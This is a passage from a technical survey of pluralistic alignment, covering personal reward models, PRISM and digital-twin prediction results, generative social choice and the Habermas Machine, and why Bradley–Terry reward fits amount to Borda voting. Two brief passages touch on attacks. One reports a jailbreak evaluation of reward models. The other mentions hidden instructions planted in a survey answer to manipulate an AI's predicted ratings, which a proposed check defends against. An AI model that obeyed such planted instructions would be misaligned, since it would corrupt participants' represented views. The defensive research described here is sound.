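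They described each outcome by 23 features: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 kinds of character, and the total. Each voter had a list β of 23 weights. The model assumed normally distributed noise, as in Thurstone's model, so a voter chose outcome x over outcome z with probability Φ(β · (x − z)). They fitted β separately for each voter, and the fitted weights predicted that voter's preference in any dilemma with these features, including dilemmas that nobody had seen. To make decisions quickly, they averaged everyone's weights into one model, which chose the same outcome as a simulated vote among the individual models in 98.2% of tests with two options.

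That figure doesn't show that the individual models were accurate, because both sides of the comparison used them. Noothigattu and colleagues could check the learning step only with simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. With ten features, group decisions based on the learned weights matched those based on the true weights 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% after 100. The real voters each made half as many comparisons as in the 30-comparison test, and their choices involved more than twice as many features. When there are fewer comparisons than weights, the fit can usually make the gaps in score arbitrarily large.

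Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few. They cite Kim and colleagues, who later assumed that all voters' weights come from a common distribution and predicted choices on the same dataset more accurately. Noothigattu and colleagues also describe a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, in which a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees compared organisations that could receive food donations. Many answered up to 100 questions, and models of individual participants predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. So it is possible to learn each person's preferences accurately when a few features describe the options and each person answers many questions, but neither condition usually holds for text.

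### Personal reward models with simulated raters

Barreto and colleagues tested their factor model on about 61,000 pairs of replies with simulated raters. Each rater liked or disliked each of 13 measurable features of a reply, such as its length or number of adverbs, giving 8,192 possible raters. After ten answers from a new rater, the model predicted the rater's other choices correctly about 70% of the time. More than 30 answers improved its accuracy only slightly.

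The test also showed that the features have to come from training that distinguishes between raters. When Barreto and colleagues trained an ordinary shared reward model and then fitted personal weights to its internal features, the personalized model did no better than the shared one. A likely reason is that if half the raters like adverbs and half dislike them, their choices cancel out in the pooled data, so training doesn't push the shared model to represent adverbs.

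In another experiment, eight or ten existing reward models served as the raters, and the factor model received 50 judgements from each new rater. The factor model usually matched or beat the shared model. However, Barreto and colleagues had kept only the pairs on which at least three raters disagreed with the majority, which favours a personal model.

Simulated raters are common in this field. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) lists three popular benchmarks. Two use constructed preferences for different aspects of quality, and the third simulates users by combining existing reward models. When a simulated rater's preferences are built as a weighted sum, they are easy to fit with a model that assumes weighted sums.

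### Results with real people

PRISM is a harder test. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote their own prompts and rated replies from 21 language models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Accuracy figures depend on which pairs a test includes. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses a benchmark version that has 720 of these users and leaves out pairs whose ratings were less than 10% apart.

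Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, compared several methods on PRISM and on summaries of Reddit posts. They used data from 1,287 people in PRISM and reserved half of those people for testing how well the methods adapt to someone new. The Reddit data came from 40 raters, with up to 150 comparisons from each training rater and 50 from each new one.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
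|---|---|---|
| One shared Bradley–Terry model | 64.4% | 68.1% |
| Latent variable | 64.3% | 67.8% |
| Mixture of typical raters | 61.5% | 66.5% |
| Shared features, personal weights | 63.0% | 68.6% |
| Shared features, personal weights from a trained starting point | 64.9% | 69.3% |

The last row is Cai and colleagues' method. They choose starting weights that work well after a single adjustment to a new rater's comparisons, and in training they emphasize raters whom the model predicts poorly. The method reached 65.3% and 69.7% with newer embeddings, but it beat the shared model by only about one percentage point, and the other personal methods did no better than the shared model on PRISM. Ghafouri and colleagues found that ratings in PRISM are inconsistent, so part of the remaining error may be impossible to remove.

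Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM participants back two years later, and 530 of them talked to four versions of a language model without knowing which was which. Besides the original model, there was a pooled version trained further on everyone's PRISM judgements, and a personal version that also had a component for each participant, built from shared parts with personal weights. The fourth version received a description of the participant in its instructions. When participants saw one reply from each, they chose the personal version 31.8% of the time, the pooled version 28.5%, the original 22.0% and the version with a description 17.7%.

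Training on pooled judgements raised ratings of whole conversations by 4.3 points out of 100, and the personal component added only another 1.5. Participants' tastes had probably not changed much since 2023, as 92% agreed that the preferences they wrote down that year still applied. The extra training also made replies longer, and participants rated longer replies more highly, but the personal version still scored higher than the original after adjusting for length.

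Personal adjustments with very few parameters can help more. Raj kept a shared reward model and fitted only two numbers for each PRISM participant, one for how high their ratings were in general and one for how much their ratings changed with the shared score. This reduced the typical error in predicted ratings from 25.5 points to 23.7, and pulling the estimates towards the average reduced it to 23.3. But these numbers only shift and stretch the shared scores, so everyone still gets the same ranking as long as the stretch is positive.

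### Whether the models replace people with stereotypes

One objection is that such a model assigns Fay the preferences of people who resemble her instead of learning her own. In the two-type example, 18% of the people who pick a concise reply once are expansive. The model predicts a 77% chance that they will pick the concise reply again, when the true figure is 20%. More answers correct this mistake, but they don't help if Fay fits neither type. Suppose she picks the concise reply half the time. One concise and one longer choice have a combined probability of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for an expansive rater and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for a terse one. The more she answers, the higher the probability the model assigns to her being expansive, and it ends up predicting a 20% chance that she picks the concise reply instead of 50%.

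A model with continuous weights avoids this, because enough answers from Fay can move her weight on brevity to any value. A shared model also stereotypes Fay, since it treats her as an average of everyone. The objection is therefore strongest against models that rely on fixed groups or stated characteristics and never use Fay's own answers. Bose and colleagues similarly note that predefined groups can hide the differences within each group.

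The evidence suggests that demographic characteristics are a poor substitute for a person's own judgements. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English explained the two personal numbers. After correction for multiple tests, the only remaining link was between gender and how high people's ratings were in general, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. The two numbers describe how people use a rating scale, though, not which replies they prefer. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, conversations averaged 52 points when the model's instructions contained only demographic information, 59 when they also summarised the person's earlier preferences, and 65 for the personal version. The versions with descriptions gave shorter replies, which explains much of the gap.

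Grouping people can still help when individual data are very scarce. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) cites a finding that grouping Moral Machine voters by country made predictions more accurate, perhaps because of shared culture. However, Kirk and colleagues found that their participants preferred methods that ask them directly. Participants rated the acceptability of personalisation at 74 out of 100 when it used explicit judgements and stated preferences, and at 53 when it used sources such as demographics, chat history or psychological profiles.

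It is harder to tell whether personal reward models fail people with unusual tastes. Cai and colleagues report that their method was right only 38% of the time for the 10% of PRISM participants it predicted worst, and the other methods did worse. These results are below chance, but luck could explain most of them. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each person had ten independent test pairs, the lowest-scoring 10% would still average about 37%.

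## Language models that predict a person's ratings

Fay could tell a language model in one sentence that she dislikes sports metaphors, even if a personal reward model has no feature for them. In their work on generative social choice, Fish and colleagues use explanations like this to predict how people would rate new statements.

The researchers tested the method on abortion policy. They recruited 100 US residents online to match the country by gender and by vote in the 2020 presidential election. In August 2024, these participants answered four open questions, such as what their opinions were rooted in and where they felt uncertain, and summarised their position in three sentences. They also read five example statements on how society should deal with abortion, rated how well each captured their view on a seven-point scale from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6), and gave a reason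 for each rating.

Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer discriminative queries, each about one person and one statement. They gave the model the person's answers and earlier ratings, and asked for the number the person would enter next. They then averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If the model gives 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the predicted rating is 4.4.

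Fish and colleagues tested the predictions by hiding one of each person's five ratings at a time and predicting it from the other four, which gave 500 predictions. On average, the predictions were off by 0.93 points. The researchers also compared the ratings in pairs, including ratings by different people and of different statements. When the true ratings in a pair differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

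A model that used only the popularity of each statement could also do well on this test. But it would be right only half the time when comparing two people's ratings of the same statement, because it would predict the same rating for both. GPT-4o was right in 83.3% of these cases, so it must have used information about the individuals. It was right in 87.4% of cases when comparing two ratings by the same person.

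Part of this success could come from detecting that some people give high ratings to everything. A prediction made by adding a person's general generosity to a statement's popularity would beat guessing on both tests. On abortion, however, this method probably wouldn't get far above 50% for two people rating the same statement, since people who like statements on one side tend to dislike statements on the other.

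### Writing statements that a group would accept

A generative query returns a new statement instead of a rating. It takes a group S and a number r, and finds the statement whose r-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible. Suppose four people would rate statement P at 6, 6, 1 and 0, and statement Q at 4, 4, 4 and 3. With r = 2, P is better, because its second-highest rating is 6 and Q's is 4. With r = 4, only the lowest rating counts, so Q is better, because its lowest rating is 3 and P's is 0.

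GPT-4o wrote good statements for people who already agreed with each other, but it was poor at finding such people in a larger group. Fish and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to find them instead. They had GPT-4o write statements for several clusters, predicted everyone's ratings of those statements and kept the one that did best on the query.

The aim was a slate of five statements that represents the population proportionally. With 100 people, each statement stands for 20 of them. The slate fails if at least 20 people would all give another statement a certain rating or higher, but each of them is assigned a statement they rate below that. A slate that avoids this satisfies what Fish and colleagues call "balanced justified representation".

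With perfect answers to the queries, a simple procedure guarantees that in any group of 20 people who would all rate some statement at 5 or more, at least one person is assigned a statement they rate at 5 or more. The procedure finds the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, assigns it to the 20 people who like it most, and repeats with the remaining 80 until everyone has a statement. When the first member of such a group is assigned a statement, the procedure could have chosen the one the whole group rates at 5 or more, so the statement it chose has a 20th-highest rating of at least 5. That member is among the 20 people who like the chosen statement most, and so rates it at 5 or more. For 100 people and five statements, the procedure needs five generative queries and 300 discriminative ones.

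Fish and colleagues then showed 100 other US residents the finished slate and five statements that GPT-4o had written in a single step after reading all the original answers. They matched 20 people to each statement on a slate so that the average rating was as high as possible.

| Slate | Captured "excellently" or "exceptionally" | Less than "well" | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative social choice | 84 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 5.31 |
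| GPT-4o in a single step | 78 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 5.15 |

These are real ratings, so the trial is stronger evidence than predictions alone. But it tests the slate, not the predictions for individuals, because the matching used the new participants' actual answers. The simple method came close, so much of the success may be due to GPT-4o's ability to summarise opinions. The two slates differed more when Fish and colleagues checked each against the statements on the other, looking for the largest group with a complaint. A group had a complaint if all its members rated the same statement from the other slate above some level and their assigned statement below it. The largest such group had five people for Fish and colleagues' slate and nine for the single-step slate. Neither number is close to the 20 needed for a violation, but people rated only ten statements, and there might be a better one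 that nobody wrote.

### How many people a query must cover

The procedure's first generative query covers all 100 people, but a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. In a national vote, each query could cover only a small part of the population. Fish and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail with such limited queries.

Suppose queries may cover at most 16 of the 100 people. One statement would please everybody, but every set of 16 people also has a private statement that pleases only them. A query about any 16 people may return their private statement, which they like just as much as the popular one. Five private statements please at most 80 people. The other 20 would all prefer the popular statement and are numerous enough to deserve it, but the process may never find it.

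Larger queries help only in principle. If each query may cover an eighth of the population, a process that guarantees representation with k statements for n people can need at least

(2/k) · e^(n/(12k))

generative queries, however many discriminative queries it also makes. For ten statements and 10,000 people, that is about 3 × 10^35.

These cases require a private statement for every possible set of people, which real opinions are unlikely to allow. Fish and colleagues formalize this with the VC dimension of the statement space, which measures how freely statements can divide people rather than how freely preferences can order pairs. It is the size d of the largest group of possible people in which every subset has a statement that all of its members, and no one else in the group, rate above some threshold.

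If opinions lie on a line from left to right, and people prefer statements close to their own position, the people who rate a statement above a threshold form an interval. Intervals can pick out any subset of two people, but with three people, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. Fish and colleagues give an example with three dimensions, in which people are socially liberal or conservative, fiscally liberal or conservative, and religious or secular. The people who like a statement then lie inside a sphere around it, and spheres in three dimensions have a VC dimension of 4.

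When d is finite, each generative query needs to cover only a random sample of people. The sample's size is at most a constant times

k⁴ · (d + log(k/p)),

where p is the accepted probability of failure. The size of the population doesn't appear in this formula, so the same sample would do for a town or a country. Nor does anyone have to know which dimensions matter, as long as they have an upper limit on d.

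The required samples are still large. For five statements in the example with spheres, and a failure probability of one in a million, the formula gives about 12,000 people, leaving out the constant factor. At 200 tokens per person, one query would need more than 2 million tokens, but GPT-4o's limit is 128,000. If the only assumption about opinions is that statements are at most 100 English words long, Fish and colleagues' bound on d is about 2,000, and the sample grows to more than a million people. The theorem shows that the required sample stops growing with the population, but it gives little indication of how large a sample is needed in practice.

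### What prediction errors cost

All these guarantees assume perfect answers. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, allow for errors. Each predicted rating may be wrong by up to β points. The statement that a generative query returns may fall short of the best one by up to δ points in the ratings its supporters give it. A modified procedure, which lowers the required rating step by step, then keeps its guarantee up to a loss of

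2β + δ

points. It doesn't need to know how large the errors are.

The prediction error β counts twice because it can affect two stages. First, the model may underrate a good statement by β for everyone in a group, so the procedure passes over it until the required rating has fallen by that much. Then the model may overrate the statement that the procedure assigns to them by β. Suppose β and δ are both 1, and every member of a group large enough to deserve a statement would rate the same statement at 6. The procedure guarantees only that at least one member will receive a statement they rate at 3 or higher. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure with queries this inaccurate can guarantee a smaller loss.

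But β is the largest error, so the average error of 0.93 in the abortion trial is compatible with a β of 3 or more. At β = 3, the guarantee allows a loss of 6 points, the full length of that trial's scale. Boehmer and colleagues found that their procedures did far better than the guarantee in simulations with random errors. Real errors may do more harm than random ones but less than the worst case, because a language model that misjudges one viewpoint will make the same mistake about everyone who holds it.

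The theory also allows a generative query to miss some of a statement's potential supporters, or to search only among statements shorter than the permitted length. With these errors, a group must be larger before the guarantee applies to it, but the guaranteed rating stays the same. If the query finds a statement with only 80% of the best possible support, the group must be 25% larger.

### Predictions in place of real ratings

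Boehmer and colleagues applied their procedure to reviews of two drugs and to comments from an online consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. They couldn't ask the original writers to rate the new statements, so they had GPT-4o predict the ratings and treated its predictions as the true ratings. Reusing the procedure's own predictions would have favoured it, so they wrote a different prompt for the evaluation, which made the model reason in steps before giving a number. By this measure, the procedure outperformed four alternatives on every dataset.

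Boehmer and colleagues tested both prompts on 51 users of the consultation, using five comments that each user had voted for and five they had voted against. With either prompt, the average predicted rating was higher for the supported comments than for the opposed ones for 84% of users. They also calculated the gap between these two averages for each user, and the gaps from the two prompts had a correlation of only 0.13 across users.

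They take the low correlation as a sign that the prompts are largely independent, which is what an evaluation needs. It also has a less welcome implication. If the two prompts are equally good and their errors are independent, each one's gaps have a correlation of only about 0.36 with the true gaps, since 0.36² is 0.13. The prompts would then usually tell which comments a user supports, but only poorly how strongly. (The correlation could also be low because the true gaps hardly differ between users.)

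The two prompts' errors also overlapped more than independent errors would. Both prompts were right for 39 users, exactly one was right for eight, and neither was right for four. If the errors were independent, both prompts would be wrong for about one user. The numbers are small, but shared errors are plausible because both prompts used the same model. For instance, Boehmer and colleagues had noticed that language models tend to rate short, generic statements too highly, and they adjusted the procedure's predictions to correct for this.

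Independent errors largely cancel when researchers compare the average ratings of two slates over 80 people. They cancel much less in results about individuals, such as how satisfied the least satisfied quarter is, or whether a particular group has a complaint. Shared errors don't cancel at all. If GPT-4o overrates a certain style of statement with both prompts, the procedure will select that style and the evaluation will score it too highly. Having real people rate even a small random sample of the statements would show how large this effect is.

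Researchers still use predicted ratings in place of people's own. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), simulated lawmakers rate statements that a language model wrote to bridge their positions. The paper's confidence intervals come from repeating the generation five times and resampling the results. They measure how much the simulated ratings vary, but not how far they are from the ratings the real lawmakers would give.

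### Predicted votes in the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine predicts its participants' rankings with a model trained for that task rather than a prompted one. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a personal reward model with 1.4 billion parameters. It takes a participant's written opinion, 65 words long on average, and scores each candidate statement by how much that person is likely to agree. The researchers trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss on the rankings of earlier participants. Unlike a factor model, it learns no weights for a new person, so its only information about Fay is what she writes.

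A voting rule called the Schulze method then combines the predicted rankings. Tessler and colleagues chose it because near-identical candidates don't split the vote, which matters when one language model writes all 16 candidates.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were trained and could earn bonuses, but they weren't professionals. After participants criticised the winning statement, they preferred the revised version in 64% to 68% of cases. These results are for the whole system, including the model that writes the statements, so they are only indirect evidence that the predicted rankings are accurate. A system with mediocre predictions could still do well if most of its candidate statements were good.

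### Simulated survey respondents

The largest tests of individual predictions come from research on "digital twins", language models that answer survey questions as a particular person would. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each. They reported that models based on these interviews reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people did themselves two weeks later. Another project, Twin-2K-500, asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the project's twins were about 72% accurate, or 88% after dividing by how accurately participants repeated their own answers.

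*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) shows that such accuracy figures can be high even if a model uses no information about the person. Suppose the average answer to a question is 60 on a 100-point scale, Bob answers 80 and Alice answers 40. Predicting 60 for both is off by 20 points each time, which counts as 80% accuracy but doesn't distinguish Bob from Alice. Ahn and colleagues compared language models with this baseline, the average answer of the other participants, on four datasets. They also subtracted the average from every answer and calculated how much of the remaining variation between people the models explained.

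| Dataset | Accuracy of the language model | Accuracy of the average answer | Personal variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| 18 later studies with the same pool of people | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| 2016 US election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

In every comparison, the average answer predicted people's answers better than the models did. Random changes of mind don't explain this result. When participants in Twin-2K-500 answered the same questions again about four weeks later, 61.2% of the personal variation persisted, so a perfect model could have explained that much. Most of the stable variation was specific to a question. For example, someone might like jazz more than most people do but like coriander less. The models captured about a tenth of this question-specific variation, while a person's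 own earlier answer to the same question captured 58%.

Giving models more information about a person improved their predictions slightly. In the later studies, the share of personal variation explained rose from 0.1% with no description of the person to 2.2% with demographic data and 4.4% with the full survey record. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't exceed this. Training two models on people's answers made their predictions of question-specific tastes worse. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, November 2026) reported that reorganising a person's survey history into background, decision-making style and evaluations raised accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points for two small GPT-5.4 models.

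These results look much worse than those of Fish and colleagues. If answers and predictions follow a normal distribution, explaining 4.4% of the personal variation means correctly predicting which of two people gives the higher answer about 57% of the time. GPT-4o's predictions on abortion were correct 83.3% of the time. The comparison is rough, but the difference is too large to be an artefact of the measures. A likely reason is that GPT-4o was given each person's ratings of four other statements about abortion and a long explanation of their views on it, whereas the twins usually had to predict answers about topics that the earlier surveys hadn't covered. Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast within Twin-2K-500. The twins' predictions explained about a quarter of the stable question-specific variation on ten questions about support for policies, but less than 1% on 29 other questions.

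Someone who wants to predict how Alice would rate new statements should therefore ask her about the topic rather than rely on a general profile. How they ask may also matter. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, a language model led 30 people through a conversation in which they criticised examples of an AI agent's behaviour and worked out what they wanted. A second model used the conversation to judge new behaviour, and was 9% to 12% more accurate than a version without the reflection.

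Even relevant judgements may not help when the options differ only subtly. Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online research, tried to predict which chatbot response a person preferred and was right at most about 66% of the time. Adding the person's profile, past judgements or stated reasoning made no difference. Prolific suggests that this is a natural ceiling, because a single factor explains 65% of the variance in its raters' scores. But a share of variance and a rate of correct predictions are different quantities, so the match may well be a coincidence.

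The average answer is a hard baseline to beat, but it isn't available for a statement that a language model has just written, because nobody has rated the statement yet. The twins' average predictions followed people's average answers fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.77 in the later studies. That could be enough to choose which statements are worth showing to people, but not for proportional representation, which depends on knowing who likes which statement.

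### Groups that the average hides

A model that predicts nearly the same answer for everyone does worst for people far from the average. In three of the four datasets, the predictions for a question varied only about half to two thirds as much as the real answers. If 70% of one group and 30% of an equally large group support a policy, a model that predicts 50% for both gets the total right but misses the disagreement between the groups. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) also points out that matching a population's totals doesn't show that a simulation preserves individual answers or the relationships within subgroups.

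Tessler and colleagues tested how much weight the Habermas Machine gives to minority opinions. They placed opinions and group statements on a line between agreement and disagreement, and estimated how much each side's opinions had influenced the statement. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average and had a weight of 29% in the first statements, so the predicted votes didn't underweight them on average. Their weight rose to 36% after participants had read a statement and criticized it. The test doesn't show whether the model predicts minority members' rankings as accurately as those of the majority, because it measures only the position of the finished statements.

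### Whether a prediction can replace consent

A prediction of Alice's ratings, however accurate, doesn't mean that she has agreed to anything. Similarly, nobody may sign a contract for her just because they can predict that she would sign it if asked. A real vote also lets her abstain, change her mind after talking to others, or refuse to take part, and she can be held to the result because she had those choices.

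To guard against wrong predictions in high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues propose a rule of "trust, but verify". Participants rate the slate along with statements that other participants wrote, and adopt the slate only if none of those statements reveals a large enough group with a complaint. Otherwise, they can run the process again, or choose a slate that passes the test using only the statements they have rated. The outcome is then no worse than that of an ordinary vote on those statements, even if the predictions were completely wrong or someone manipulated them, for example by hiding instructions to the language model in a survey answer.

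This protects people against any statement that a participant thought of, but not against better ones that nobody wrote. It also takes a lot of reading. A hundred participants could each rate a hundred short statements, but ten thousand couldn't each rate ten thousand, and would each have to rate a sample.

The Habermas Machine also leaves the final choice to people, so its predictions determine only which statements they see. But if the model misjudges Alice, it may discard the statement she would have liked best, and she will never know it existed. Showing participants a few randomly chosen discarded statements would let them detect such mistakes.

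The objection also depends on how the result is used. Boehmer and colleagues intend their method at most to inform decisions. A council that wants to know what residents think needs an accurate summary, which doesn't require residents' consent the way a law does. In Coyne's terms, their answers then serve as evidence. But the objection applies again if the council treats the summary as a vote, which becomes more tempting as the predictions improve.

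People could also agree in advance to let a model answer for them, as shareholders appoint someone to vote for them. This is real consent, but only to the procedure. The consent would be stronger if Alice could see the ratings predicted for her, correct them and withdraw. She could review the ratings for a slate of five statements in a few minutes, but not those for the hundreds of thousands of replies that a reward model may score while a language model is being trained.

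## What a single ranking means when people disagree

An ordinary reward model gives each response one score for everybody. Suppose 60% of raters share Bob's taste for bluntness and rank three replies to the panicking presenter in the order A, B, C, while the other 40%, like Alice, rank them B, C, A. No single set of scores fits both groups, so fitting the model to everyone's rankings amounts to holding a vote. The loss function and the texts that raters happened to compare determine the voting rule.

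### The Borda score

Raters compare responses drawn from a pool, usually the output of one or more language models. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to another response drawn at random from the pool, with ties counting as half. Halpern and colleagues state the central theorem that, given unlimited comparisons and the freedom to give each response any score, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses exactly by their Borda scores.

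The proof is short. Let D(z) be the share of response z in the pool, P(y over z) the share of raters who prefer y to z, and r the fitted scores. At the best fit, a small change to any one score can't reduce the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) is zero. For each response y, this means that

Σ D(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ D(z) · P(y over z),

where both sums run over all responses z in the pool. The right-hand side is y's Borda score. The left-hand side is the function f(t) = Σ D(z) · σ(t − r(z)) at t = r(y). This function is the same for every response and always increases with t, so a response has a higher fitted score exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The proof requires finite fitted scores, and therefore Ford's condition on chains of wins. The equation itself already appears in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results.

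In the example, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. If the pool contains the three replies equally often, A's Borda score is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 and B's is (0.4 + 0.5 + 1)/3. The 0.5 in each sum comes from comparing a reply with itself.

| Pool | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| A and B 45% each, C 10% | 0.555 | 0.505 | 0.23 |

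With equal shares, B comes first although 60% of raters prefer A. The fitted scores put B 0.31 points ahead, which predicts that 58% of raters will pick B over A, when only 40% do. B always beats C, while A beats it only 60% of the time, so B gains more than A from being compared with C often. If A and B are equally common, B ranks first only when C makes up more than 20% of the pool. The order of A and B therefore depends on how often a language model wrote C, even if no rater changes their mind.

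There is a case for ranking B first, since B is everybody's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40%. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, and critics object that this rewards blandness. Many developers replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority verdict before they fit the scores. Whether or not they intend to, they are then using Copeland's rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats by majority. Under this rule, A comes first however common C is, but a majority of 51% counts as much as one of 99%.

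Borda's rule also rewards strategic answers, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) point out in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Suppose the raters who favour A pretend to prefer C to B. With equal shares in the pool, B's Borda score falls from 0.63 to 0.43, and A wins with its unchanged score of 0.57. A still wins if only slightly more than a third of them do this.

### Hidden context

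In this example, the rater's group affects their choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything like this hidden context. Besides the rater's identity, it can include the day of the week, a lapse of judgement or the instructions the rater was following.

"Distributional Preference Learning" gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% and lose 1 point of utility when the chatbot mentions the grants, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grants then raises average utility by 3.2 points, but users prefer the response without them in 80% of comparisons, so training makes the chatbot mention them less.

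The size of the gain doesn't matter because a Borda score is an average of ranks. Each rater contributes the share of the pool that they rank below the response. A student who badly needs the grant can do no more than put the reply that mentions it at the top. This hurts minorities with a lot at stake, but it also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to extreme preferences could be dangerous.

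They prove that, except for some unusual noise distributions, the Borda order matches the order of average utilities if the hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every response. Reactions to Pell Grants don't fit this assumption, because they vary far more than reactions to most other advice. Without such an assumption, no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

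A developer can still try to detect the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that output a probability distribution of scores for each response. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts that raters pick y over z with probability

Φ( (μ(y) − μ(z)) / √(s(y)² + s(z)²) ).

Another assigns probabilities to points on a fixed scale. A wide distribution suggests that the response's value depends on something the model can't see.

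One test of the method used a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Models trained on the mixture had no information about which instruction applied to a comparison. In the version with means and standard deviations, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the mixture. So the method detected that information was missing, though the figures for the separate datasets were also below 100%.

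The researchers then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. They measured how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one, and how often it predicted raters' choices about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Training data | Harmful reply scored higher | Helpfulness choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
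| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution on a fixed scale, using its mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution on a fixed scale, using its 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each response by the low end of its score distribution penalises responses that are very good by one standard and very bad by the other. This suits safety, where a developer would rather lose a good response than allow a terrible one. It would suit Pell Grants poorly, because information that divides people would score badly however much it helps some of them. The impossibility result also applies to this method, which can infer distributions from comparisons only by assuming that each response's scores vary independently. That assumption failed for Carol and the typo.

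### Near-duplicates in the pool

Near-duplicates split the vote when raters choose among several responses. They also change the scores when raters compare only pairs, because they change what each response is compared with. With one copy each of A, B and C, B leads. Adding three paraphrases of B that everyone finds exactly as good as the original raises A's Borda score to 0.583 and lowers B's to 0.567, which puts A first. B's score falls because most of its comparisons are now ties with its own copies, and it is seldom compared with C, which it beats easily.

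To avoid this, *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) requires that when someone adds a response very similar to an existing one, the two get nearly equal scores and all the earlier scores barely change. The standard fit does not meet this requirement. The paper's remedy weights each response by its uniqueness, measured as the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the pool. The fit then multiplies the loss for each pair by both responses' weights. If four wordings of B lie close together, they share roughly the weight that B alone would have had.

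Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit passes the test if the space is bounded, raters' choice rates change gradually between neighbouring responses, and the fit includes a small penalty on large scores. When the responses are spread evenly over the space, the weighted and standard fits are the same.

The guarantee depends on the chosen measure of distance. If an embedding places "with food" next to "without food", two opposite instructions count as near-duplicates, and the condition on choice rates fails. The ranking also still depends on the pool, because each response is weighted by the amount of space around it instead of by how often a language model wrote it. If C is an unusual reply with nothing near it, its weight could easily exceed 20%, which would put B ahead of A again.

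### When everyone agrees and the score does not

If everyone prefers B to C, and each person's preferences are transitive, B beats every other response at least as often as C does. B's Borda score is then higher, so an unrestricted fit never contradicts a unanimous preference. A reward model that computes scores from shared features can contradict one. Luise Ge and others proved this in 2024 for scores that are weighted sums of fixed features, as Halpern and colleagues recount. The proof covers the Bradley–Terry loss and many other losses, and assumes that the developer sees every rater's choice on every pair.

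Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a small example, which we can restate in terms of tips and sympathetic remarks. A single rater values a remark twice as much as a tip. She compares three replies:

| Reply | Tips | Sympathetic remarks |
|---|---|---|
| K | 20 | 10 |
| L | 10 | 10 |
| M | 9 | 11 |

She ranks them K, M, L. Suppose the developer limits the length of the weight vector to 0.1. The best Bradley–Terry fit then gives about 0.1 points per tip and 0.006 per remark, which wrongly ranks L above M. K differs from the other replies by ten or eleven tips, so a high weight on tips greatly reduces the loss on two of the three comparisons. L and M differ by only one tip and one remark, so ranking them correctly would reduce the loss very little.

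With a single consistent rater, removing the limit on the size of the weights would solve the problem. When raters disagree, the disagreement keeps the weights small even if the developer sets no limit, because large weights would make the model very confident and therefore badly wrong about the choices of the raters it ranks against. With small weights, the model can misrank a pair on which everyone agrees because it is fitting larger or more frequent differences elsewhere.

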